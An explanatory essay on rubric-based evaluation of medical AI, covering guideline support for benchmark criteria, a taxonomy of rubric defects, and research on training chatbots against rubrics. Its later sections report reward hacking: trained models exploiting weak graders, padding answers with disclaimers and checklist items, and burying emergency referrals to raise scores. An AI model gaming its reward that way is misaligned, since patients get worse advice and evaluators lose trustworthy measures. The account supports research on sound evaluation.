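| Atrial fibrillation | 64% | 6 of 17 |

The obesity and diabetes guidelines were developed with equal rigour, but the obesity guideline offered much less to a patient with several diseases. The heart failure guideline scored lower for rigour but did far better on the 17 questions. Those questions mostly cover whether a guideline discusses a subject, so they don't test whether the advice is right either.

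A well-made guideline can still recommend the wrong thing. Its writers may search thoroughly, declare their interests and explain themselves clearly, but have only trials of younger or healthier people to work from. Or the trials may have measured a laboratory result when patients care about staying alive and out of hospital. A guideline with a good AGREE score is less likely to contain some mistakes, especially careless or self-interested ones. But AGREE only covers how people produced the guideline, so someone still has to check whether patients do better when it is followed.

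### The guidelines behind HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional, so the criteria might draw on experience that guidelines lack. Kaul and Khurshid tested this with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They set aside 150 of the 1,135 criteria as non-clinical, such as those about formatting. For each of the remaining 985, they had the model search for a relevant passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document.

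It found support for 881 criteria, or 89%. The document had nothing relevant to another 67, contradicted 28, and for the remaining 9 stated that the evidence was missing or that experts disagreed. Kaul and Khurshid inspected the results and, to allow for mistakes, claim only that 86% of the criteria have support.

They contrast this with the 55% to 60% of real care that follows guidelines, and suspect that physicians asked to write criteria rely on official documents instead of their full experience. That may be true, but the share of written criteria that a guideline supports is a different measure from the share of actual care that agrees with guidelines. A doctor might write only well-supported criteria and still forget half of them in a busy clinic.

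Some of the 28 contradictions may be errors by the physicians. In other cases the guideline may be out of date, or the physician may have had a good reason to depart from it for that patient. Comparing the criterion with the guideline again can't show which explanation is right, and HealthBench Professional contains no data on patient outcomes.

### A swollen ankle and a cystic fibrosis drug

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should learn from treatment outcomes and that evaluators should use them as the standard. They support this with real cases in which official documents misled AI systems.

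In the first, an 87-year-old woman has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure and low potassium. Her feet and ankles are swollen, she often misses her medicines, and a new scan shows her heart is pumping less well than before. Her drugs include diltiazem for her heart, furosemide to remove fluid, and potassium tablets.

According to a published case report, these drugs formed what doctors call a prescribing cascade:

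1. Diltiazem caused the swelling.
2. A doctor treated the swelling with furosemide, as if it were a symptom of disease.
3. Furosemide made her potassium deficiency worse, and she was taking potassium tablets as well.

Her physician replaced diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug to a once-daily version. Her heart condition and the swelling improved. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, it recommended increasing the furosemide and adding two types of drug, and described this plan as guideline-directed.

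This weakness is plausible, because guidelines seldom tell a doctor to work backwards through a list of prescriptions. The case report is weaker evidence for the treatment itself, since it describes one patient and nobody knows how she would have done on the other plan, which included drugs that reduce hospital admissions and deaths in heart failure. Official documents also contained part of the answer. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Kaul and Khurshid also tested, recommended stopping diltiazem and cited a drug-label database to explain that the drug can worsen this type of heart failure, but it failed to connect the drug with the swelling.

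The second case involves a drug label, not a guideline. A 28-year-old woman went into hospital nine times in a year with inflammation of the pancreas. Tests found a variant of unknown importance in the gene linked to cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the attacks stopped.

Kaul and Khurshid turned this into a multiple-choice question, with "effective, with low certainty" as the right answer and "ineffective" as one of the wrong ones. They then copied the automated checks from RxQA, a benchmark that uses drug labels to verify its answers. Given the label, Gemini approved "ineffective". When they added the case report, it chose the right answer. It also correctly rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose illness came from alcohol, so the report had not made it approve everything.

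A label lists the uses for which a company may market a drug, and in some fields between 30% and 80% of prescriptions are for other uses. So the fact that ivacaftor's label doesn't mention pancreatitis is no evidence that the drug doesn't work for it. One recovery is weak evidence that it does, but "low certainty" already reflects that weakness. The example does not show that RxQA's published questions are wrong, because pharmacists also check those.

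In a third example, OpenEvidence recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man, relying on a 2018 cholesterol guideline and ignoring a newer blood test that many researchers consider more accurate. Kaul and Khurshid use this to show that guidelines go out of date, but they also note that the man was three years too young for the recommendation the system cited. In that respect, the system should have followed the guideline more carefully.

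### Tying criteria more closely to the evidence

Other researchers have instead tied their criteria more tightly to guidelines. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that generates questions about a guideline and a rubric for each question. Their published sample uses an American lung cancer guideline and has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. The criteria cover what an answer must, should or might usefully include, as well as dangerous errors, the worst of which fail the answer whatever else it gets right.

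This makes rubrics cheaper to produce and lets anyone trace a criterion to its source. In a validation exercise, the system's output agreed with clinicians' judgement 90% of the time (κ = 0.77). But the system discards any invented case that its documents don't support at all. Only 7 of the 92 questions are of the hardest kind, where the evidence is incomplete, and models did worst on those. GPT-5 scored 0.45 on them, compared with 0.72 on factual questions. A benchmark built this way is least useful for patients like Boyd's, whose combination of diseases no document covers.

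*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that problem. The benchmark has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the exact passage that supports it. Physicians also had to confirm that the passage applied to the patient, considering age, other diseases and current medicines. That check would have caught the advice to give Mary an ACE inhibitor. The links should also show which criteria to review when a guideline changes, though Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this.

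AI systems can answer questions about guidelines correctly and still apply them poorly. In a test of ten systems, scores were between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions about guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 when the systems had to interpret a real patient's laboratory report without being told what the problem was.

The size of that drop partly depends on the criteria. Many of them required the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt didn't ask for one, so a system could give the right advice and still lose those points. Naming the source helps a doctor check the advice, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but the patient would get the same treatment either way. They also state that a benchmark like theirs can't establish that patients benefit.

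### Guidelines or outcomes

The two approaches overlap, because a good guideline is largely a summary of trial outcomes. The main question is whether answers that score better on guideline-based criteria also lead to better results for patients, especially those the trials left out. A panel that weighs many trials is less likely to be misled by a single recovery like the ivacaftor patient's, but its summary hides differences between patients and becomes more dated each year.

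Very few evaluations could show whether a language model's treatment advice benefits patients. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 studies that tested language models on treatment-related tasks, and 702 of them used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. Only 180 were reusable benchmarks focused on treatment. Of those 180, 16 used real patients' outcomes, and none used outcomes from a randomised trial.

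Trials that finish after a guideline comes out would provide a good test of guideline-based rubrics. Before the results are public, physicians could write criteria based on the guideline and use them to grade each treatment in the trial. If the criteria usually favoured the treatment that turned out better, that would strongly support such rubrics. If they did so for patients with one disease but not for patients with four, evaluators would know where to stop relying on them. ACCORD was in effect one such test, and the 7% measure failed it, but one trial can't show how often guideline-based criteria fail.

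Kaul and Khurshid propose something similar, in which AI systems predict the results of trials. They warn that the results may already be in a system's training data, so the trials have to be recent or unpublished.

Medical records cover far more people than trials do, including patients whom trials exclude. One research collection follows about 400,000 intensive care patients before, during and after their stay. But doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so a drug that helps can appear to increase deaths. Researchers can reduce this problem by selecting and comparing patients as a trial would, though they can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

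The most direct test would be to randomly assign clinics to AI systems that developers had selected by different criteria, and then compare deaths, hospital admissions and side effects. This would be slow and expensive, and Kaul and Khurshid prefer to use past experiments because new ones with AI raise ethical and practical difficulties. The expense seems justified for systems that will advise millions of patients.

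Even with outcome data, people would have to do some of the weighting. Boyd's patient might learn from a trial how much each drug lowers her risk of a stroke or a broken hip, but she would still have to decide whether the lower risk was worth taking 19 doses a day.

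## How a set of criteria can be defective

Different faults in criteria need different repairs. The freezer checklist needed another item, while the 7% blood-sugar target needed loosening for older and sicker patients. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine types in its Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT).

### Nine defects

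Most of the examples below are theirs, though the one for rigidity reverses their example of a good rubric. The numbers in brackets are points.

| Defect | Task | Faulty criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Professional tone (10); correct grammar and spelling (5) | An email with no subject line can score 100% |
| Aimed at the wrong thing | Write a haiku about winter | Five academic citations (5); a formatted reference list (5) | A good haiku scores zero |
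| Too rigid | Write Python code to read a data file | Uses one particular library (5) | Code that works equally well without it loses the points |
| Vague | Summarise a study | Clear and sufficiently detailed (10) | Graders have to guess how much detail is enough |
| Unverifiable | Add up 30 invoices | Totals are correct (10) | The grader has no list of correct totals |
| Bundled | Summarise an article | Clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging (10) | Nobody knows what a clear but inaccurate summary should get |
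| Redundant | Write an essay | Clear writing (5); clarity of prose (5); easy to understand (5) | One quality counts three times |
| Easily gamed | Give a recommendation | At least ten advantages (5); at least ten drawbacks (5) | Padding earns full marks |
| Wrongly weighted | Write a memo on whether to freeze a project | Correct filename (5); reports a certain error figure (5); clear headings (5); makes the right recommendation (1) | A memo with the wrong recommendation can score 94% |

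RIFT treats vague, unverifiable and bundled criteria as reliability problems because they make graders disagree, and the other six defects as content validity problems.

Some of these defects are easy to confuse. A grader without an answer key has to redo all the sums to check "Totals are correct", but the criterion isn't vague, since everyone knows what it means. A word like "clear" is acceptable if the rubric explains what counts as clear.

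To find redundant criteria, Aich and colleagues suggest removing one and asking whether anything except the points would change. The haemophilia rubric fails this test because two of its criteria cover the advice to call for help. Related criteria can still pass the test. For example, a data file must be in a valid format before anyone can check its fields, but a valid file may still lack the right fields, so it makes sense to check both.

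A missing criterion is harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to see. The suggested method is to list what the task requires and then check that each requirement has a criterion covering it.

The taxonomy came from three experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. GPT-5.2 proposed types of fault based on their comments, and the experts revised these over four rounds until new rubrics stopped producing new types. The taxonomy has nine types partly because the model's instructions asked for seven to ten and told it to merge similar ones when in doubt. An earlier version had eight types. It grouped rigid criteria with those aimed at the wrong thing, had no type for wrong weights, and included "low-signal" rubrics, which are too generic to separate good work from bad.

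None of the nine types covers criteria that contradict each other, such as those in *JHealthBench-L* that rewarded and penalised the same advice about screening. The detailed instructions still tell annotators to use a "self-contradictory" label for such cases, but the current list doesn't include that label.

A more serious limit is that RIFT compares criteria with the request, which may not match the person's purpose. Under RIFT, a criterion is missing only if the request implies a requirement that the rubric doesn't cover. The fish wholesaler asked for a supply contract and didn't mention the value of its stock, so someone using RIFT might well approve the freezer checklist. If an expert added a criterion about the stock, the person using RIFT might even object that nobody had asked for it.

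### Asking whether a criterion is essential

Experts can also judge criteria one at a time. In a method that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, each member of a panel calls a criterion "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of the N experts call it essential, then:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

If four out of five experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5, or 0.6. With three it is 0.2, and with two it is −0.2. The ratio ranges from −1, when no expert calls the criterion essential, to 1, when all of them do.

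A narrow majority of experts may rate a criterion "essential" by chance. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated how many experts must agree for the result to occur no more than 5% of the time if each vote were a coin toss. A panel of five must be unanimous, because at least four of five coin tosses would come up "essential" about 19% of the time. A panel of ten needs nine votes, and a panel of 40 needs 26.

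Aich and colleagues use panels of five and count a criterion as core if its ratio is above zero, which takes only three votes. Panelists voting by coin toss would reach three votes half the time. This error rate is tolerable for averages over many criteria, but it makes the label on any single criterion unreliable.

The ratio has two other weaknesses. It covers only the criteria on the list, so deleting the most important one may hardly change the average. It also favours minimum requirements. A criterion that rewards unusual perceptiveness isn't essential, since an essay can be adequate without meeting it, but a rubric with no such criteria can't distinguish adequate essays from excellent ones.

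### How much a serious failure costs

An evaluator can test the weights by calculating how much of the score a response keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. Suppose four criteria have weights of 1, 3, 3 and 3. The response keeps 9 of the 10 points if the essential criterion has a weight of 1, and 7 if it has a weight of 3.

Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the score remains when a response fails one core criterion. They used 60 human-written rubrics from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks such as reviewing how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on technical tasks at the command line. On average, 95% of the score remained.

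That is partly a result of the rubrics' length. Deleting half the criteria from these rubrics removed 7.3 on average, so a typical rubric had about 15. If all 15 had the same weight, failing one would still leave a score of 93%.

A rubric that adds up points can't easily make one criterion indispensable. For failure on that criterion alone to push the score below 50%, it would have to weigh more than all the others together. Another solution is a separate rule that fails an answer outright for the worst errors, as in the lung cancer benchmark GAPS. Aich and colleagues did not study such rules.

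They also compared each rubric's weights with the content validity ratios of its criteria. They left out 12 rubrics because every criterion had the same ratio, so no correlation could be calculated. In the remaining 48, more essential criteria tended to have larger weights, but the average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to get more points.

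### The panel was a language model

GPT-5.5 played all five judges in this comparison, though the abstract describes them as an expert panel. For the ambulance task, it answered as a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. Their instructions differed only in a one-line description.

Human experts had written the rubrics, so GPT-5.5 was disagreeing with experts about priorities in about a fifth of them, and either side could be right. An author may also have a good reason to give an essential criterion a small weight. For example, a program that saves its output under the wrong filename may be useless, but if almost every program gets the filename right, the author may prefer to keep most of the points for the difficult part.

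Some of the ten rubrics with backward weights may be chance results too. Any correlation below zero counted, however small, and each ratio rested on only five votes. All five votes came from the same model, so they weren't independent, and even a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than five people who agree. Three models from other companies repeated part of the scoring with similar results, but that check covered damaged criteria, not these ten rubrics.

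Some evidence suggests that simulated panels can do part of this work. Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, tested questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of children needing emergency care or surgery. Three language models played doctors, researchers and family members, and rated each item's relevance. The simulated panels agreed with human panels on 88.9% to 100% of the items.

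However, both kinds of panel rated most items as relevant, so they would often have agreed anyway. The human panels had between three and seven members. Relevance is also easier to judge than importance. Two panels could agree that both the filename and the recommendation belong in a rubric but disagree about which deserves more points.

### Damaging rubrics on purpose

Nobody knows for certain the right diagnosis of a natural fault, so Aich and colleagues created the faults themselves. They started with rubrics written by experts and made 720 damaged versions, each with one type of defect. They deleted criteria at random to produce rubrics with missing criteria, and had a language model introduce the other defects. For example, the model made a criterion easy to game by replacing its real test with a check for a keyword or a minimum length.

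They then took 17 measurements of each version, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and the amount of overlap. A simple statistical classifier used these measurements to identify the defect in each rubric. Tested on 480 of the damaged rubrics, it was right 75.0% of the time. Guessing among the eight defects in this test would have been right 12.5% of the time. A leading language model that had to name the defect directly was right 56.7% of the time.

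Unlike the language model, the classifier could also use measurements of the undamaged original rubric. The clearest sign of missing criteria was that the damaged rubric was on average 7.3 items shorter than the original. Someone checking a real rubric has no complete version to compare it with, so the 75.0% figure probably overstates how well this method would work in practice.

The measurements did respond strongly to some kinds of damage. When the model made about half the criteria easy to game, the average content validity ratio fell by 0.70. The other half hadn't changed, so the ratio of each damaged criterion fell by about 1.4, meaning three or four of the five simulated judges stopped calling it essential. Making criteria rigid or aiming them at the wrong thing also lowered the average sharply.

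Bundling two criteria into one raised the average relevance of the list, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task and so looks more relevant than either of the originals. Using average relevance to measure quality could therefore reward bundling, even though it makes the rubric worse.

Aich and colleagues tested wrong weights in a separate experiment with another 105 rubrics. They moved points from core criteria to minor ones without changing any wording, and 16 of the 17 measurements stayed the same. This is a good reason to check the weights separately, since a reviewer who reads each criterion on its own could approve the whole list without noticing that the points are in the wrong places.

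These experiments show that some faults have measurable effects, at least when they are severe and occur alone. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that real rubrics usually have subtler faults that overlap.

### Splitting bundled criteria

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used the eight-type version of RIFT to study existing rubrics from three medical benchmarks: HealthBench Professional, LiveMedBench and MentalHealthBench. They also tested how much bundling affects scores by changing the criteria while keeping the answers fixed.

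They looked for criteria that ask for "at least one of" or "all of" several things. They split each one into separate criteria with equal weights and had the same grader rescore the same answers.

Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points. Splitting the criterion into three, with 2 points for each sign, reduces that answer's score to 2. If the original criterion had required all three signs, an answer that mentions two would have got nothing before the split and 4 points after it.

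As this arithmetic suggests, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores and splitting "all of" criteria raised them. Scores shifted by up to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations with bundled criteria.

The changes were much smaller across whole benchmarks, where many conversations had no bundled criteria. The table gives the average scores of six models on 512 HealthBench Professional conversations before and after Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds of bundle. The graders were Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash.

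| Model that answered | Qwen as grader | GLM as grader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 → 51.7 | 56.3 → 54.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 → 51.2 | 54.2 → 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 → 44.6 | 47.6 → 46.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 → 43.2 | 48.2 → 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 → 40.8 | 46.1 → 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 → 39.6 | 40.5 → 39.9 |

Splitting didn't change the ranking of the six models under either grader, because all six lost a similar number of points. Changing the grader did affect the ranking. GLM-5.2 beat Qwen3.8 27B when Qwen was the grader and lost to it when GLM was.

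The ranking of closely matched models is less stable. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model and used only the 313 conversations that all seven had answered, two models 0.3 points apart swapped ranks under the GLM grader. In *InclusionMed*, only 0.2 points separated the top two of 22 models. A stable ranking is also little help to a hospital that requires a minimum score, or to a developer who uses the score in training.

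On MentalHealthBench, most scores rose after splitting the bundled criteria, by up to 1.8 points. Whether a benchmark's scores rise or fall depends partly on how many of its bundled criteria are penalties. If a criterion deducts 6 points for doing any of three harmful things, an answer that does one of them loses 6 points before the split and only 2 afterwards.

An "at least one of" criterion inflates the score most when an answer does only one of the listed things. Answers did only one for about 10% of such criteria on LiveMedBench and 24% on HealthBench Professional. On LiveMedBench the effect was less than one point.

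The experiment shows that bundling can change scores even when graders apply every criterion correctly, so bundling is not only a reliability problem. It doesn't show that the new scores are better. If either of two drugs would suit a patient, "recommends at least one of the following" is the right criterion, and splitting it would penalise a doctor for sensibly choosing one. A dose may be useless without the name of the drug, so a single criterion could reasonably require both. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which bundles to split.

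### Agreement about grades and about faults

Dixit and Hosseini also asked five models to look for the defects that RIFT describes in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 classed 29.6% of the criteria as bundled and 65.4% as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, but the rates varied several-fold between models.

There is reason to doubt the 65.4% figure. Kaul and Khurshid found support in guidelines or similar documents for 881 of the same 1,135 criteria, or about 78%. If both figures are right, at least 43% of the criteria are medically well supported and also defective. That's possible, because a medically sound criterion can still demand something the user didn't ask for. But people often don't know what they need to ask about medicine, so such a criterion may not be defective.

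Dixit and Hosseini measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the example of two obstetricians who label heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal and agree on 85% of them. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on 52% by chance, and their kappa is 0.69.

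Two of the models also agreed on about 85% of a sample of MentalHealthBench criteria when they looked for easily gamed ones, but their kappa was only 0.16. One flagged 8.1% of the criteria and the other 11.0%, so they would have agreed on about 83% by chance, mostly because both usually found nothing wrong. Their flags overlapped on only 2.3% of the criteria, about one in seven of those that either model flagged.

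Pairs of models agreed much more when grading answers (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88) than when judging which criteria were faulty (0.08 to 0.30). These values mean that they disagreed 12% to 26% as often as expected by chance when grading, and 70% to 92% as often when looking for faults.

Vanbelle and colleagues warn that kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement when nearly all the cases are alike. This explains some of the low kappas for rare defects. But in the MentalHealthBench sample, the two models flagged 45.1% and 59.3% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and their kappa for this common defect was still only 0.29.

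The definitions may be partly to blame. "Too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing" combines two defects, which the current version of RIFT separates. Judging whether a criterion is too rigid also requires some idea of what other good answers might look like, whereas a grader only has to consider the answer it has been given.

On MentalHealthBench, 643 criteria used explicit bundling wording such as "at least one of the following", but GLM-5.3 Flash flagged only 42 of them as bundled. It may have treated the rest as lists of acceptable alternatives, or it may have missed the bundling.

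Dixit and Hosseini's method for finding bundled criteria had problems on LiveMedBench, where the wording was less regular. One model approved 73% of a sample of the method's splits, and another approved only 27%. Allowing for this disagreement, Dixit and Hosseini estimate that between 7% and 19% of LiveMedBench's criteria are really bundled.

With agreement this low, the choice of model largely determines which criteria a developer repairs. Removing every MentalHealthBench criterion that GLM-5.3 Flash flagged as easy to game would have left about four fifths of the criteria that Qwen3.8 27B flagged.

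## What happens when a system is trained to meet the criteria

A hospital that compares two chatbots with a faulty rubric may choose the wrong one. If a developer trains a chatbot on the same rubric, its answers change to match the rubric's faults as well as its strengths. Training can therefore widen a gap between the rubric and what matters, even if that gap was too small to affect a comparison.

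### From score to reward

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). One round works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16.
2. A grader decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward, typically the weighted share of criteria met.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
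5. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If the rubric added 0.2 to every answer's reward, the advantages would be the same.

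So a rubric that overscores every answer by the same amount does no harm in this kind of training, although it would inflate a benchmark score. A rubric does harm training when it overscores some answers more than others. Suppose padding an answer with needless warnings adds 5 undeserved points, and 2% of a model's answers are padded. The average score is then only 0.1 points too high, which nobody comparing systems would notice. But in training, a padded answer always scores higher than an otherwise identical one, so the model learns to pad more often. Once every answer is padded, the average error is 5 points, and the model may then find kinds of padding that score even higher.

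### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the training reward while moving away from the purpose behind it. A system can do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as learning to cater to the grader used in training. That definition leaves out cases where the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric itself is flawed.

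Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes research on Goodhart's law as the study of how optimising a stand-in for a goal can lead away from the goal. The law also applies to people, such as a doctor who adds a drug only to get a patient's blood sugar below 7%. It is a rule of thumb, and some measures remain good when they become targets. For example, a program trained to pass a complete test for sorting would learn to sort.

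### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more precise result about incomplete objectives. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that maximizes an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising some attributes without eventually lowering others.

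The theorem states that the robot will eventually make the person worse off than any level one cares to name, if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot could fully optimise some incomplete objective and still keep returning to states that are good for the person.

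Lowering an omitted attribute doesn't lower the robot's score on its objective, so the robot will lower it whenever that frees resources for a listed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is their sum. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only the first two attributes. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

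| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while the total value rises at first, then falls below where it started. Someone who stopped checking halfway would think the system was working well.

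This theorem is about a mathematical model, and training a chatbot fits it only loosely. The robot in the model optimises without limit, but a training run usually stops after a few hundred steps. Improving one part of a medical answer also needn't make another part worse, though the parts still compete to some extent because a reader's attention is limited and every unnecessary paragraph makes the important one harder to find. The theorem doesn't predict when the losses will overtake the gains in a real system, or whether this will happen before training ends.

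### Exploiting a weak grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1%.

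Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training grader had started to mark as met. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits, weighted by points, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

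Part of the rise may occur because, as a model runs out of real improvements to make, random grading mistakes account for a larger share of its new credits even if they don't become more common. But HealthBench scores suggest that the answers did get worse. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450 while its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316.

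Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with versions of Qwen about two and four times the size, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

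Consulting three leading models every 25 steps is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks while training teaches the model what the rubric asks for, and stops shrinking when training stops helping. In every run, the stopping point based on this measure was within 100 steps of the one based on the panel's scores.

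### Losing quality under a strong grader

A stronger grader reduced the first problem but revealed another. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with that grader to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

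The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. Of their total weight, 90.2% rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers almost tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

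Factual correctness seems to have fallen because the model wrote more, not because it made mistakes at a higher rate. The judges scored answers by the number of false claims, so an answer with one or two errors scored about 5 and one with three or four scored 3. A model with a constant error rate would therefore score lower just by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. The extra mistakes still matter to a patient who acts on one of them.

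The pattern was weaker on HealthBench prompts. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the pairs with a clear result. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. That could explain why judges using those rubrics favoured the trained model less often. But the model had been trained on the other rubrics, so this balance can't explain why judges who never saw HealthBench's rubrics also disliked it less. A likelier reason is that training made its answers to HealthBench prompts only 1.7 times as long.

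Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the differences. The evidence linking inclusion criteria to lower quality is also correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the link directly by changing the weights or adding criteria for what to avoid.

### How easy points pay for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with three training runs per setting. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's individual rubrics ("coverage") rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria ("appropriateness") fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The consensus criteria were not used in training and concern matters such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

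One user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a long answer.

This happens partly because a weighted sum lets easy points make up for an important failure, as with Sadler's essays. Deciding correctly whether a baby needs urgent care takes clinical judgement, while a reminder to give fluids takes almost none. If the two criteria carry equal weight, training rewards both equally.

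The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, which is no larger than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In one rubric for a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups covering emergency advice, possible causes, tests and clear communication. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

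When criteria are grouped so that an answer earns credit only by meeting all of them, meeting an easy one adds little expected reward until the model can usually meet the others. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and four of them form a group. Under a sum, meeting any one of the four always adds 0.1 to the reward. Under grouping, it adds 0.4 if the answer also meets the other three, and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of those three half the time, independently, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the expected gain is about 0.29.

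The researchers compared several rewards in medicine:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the limit on length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
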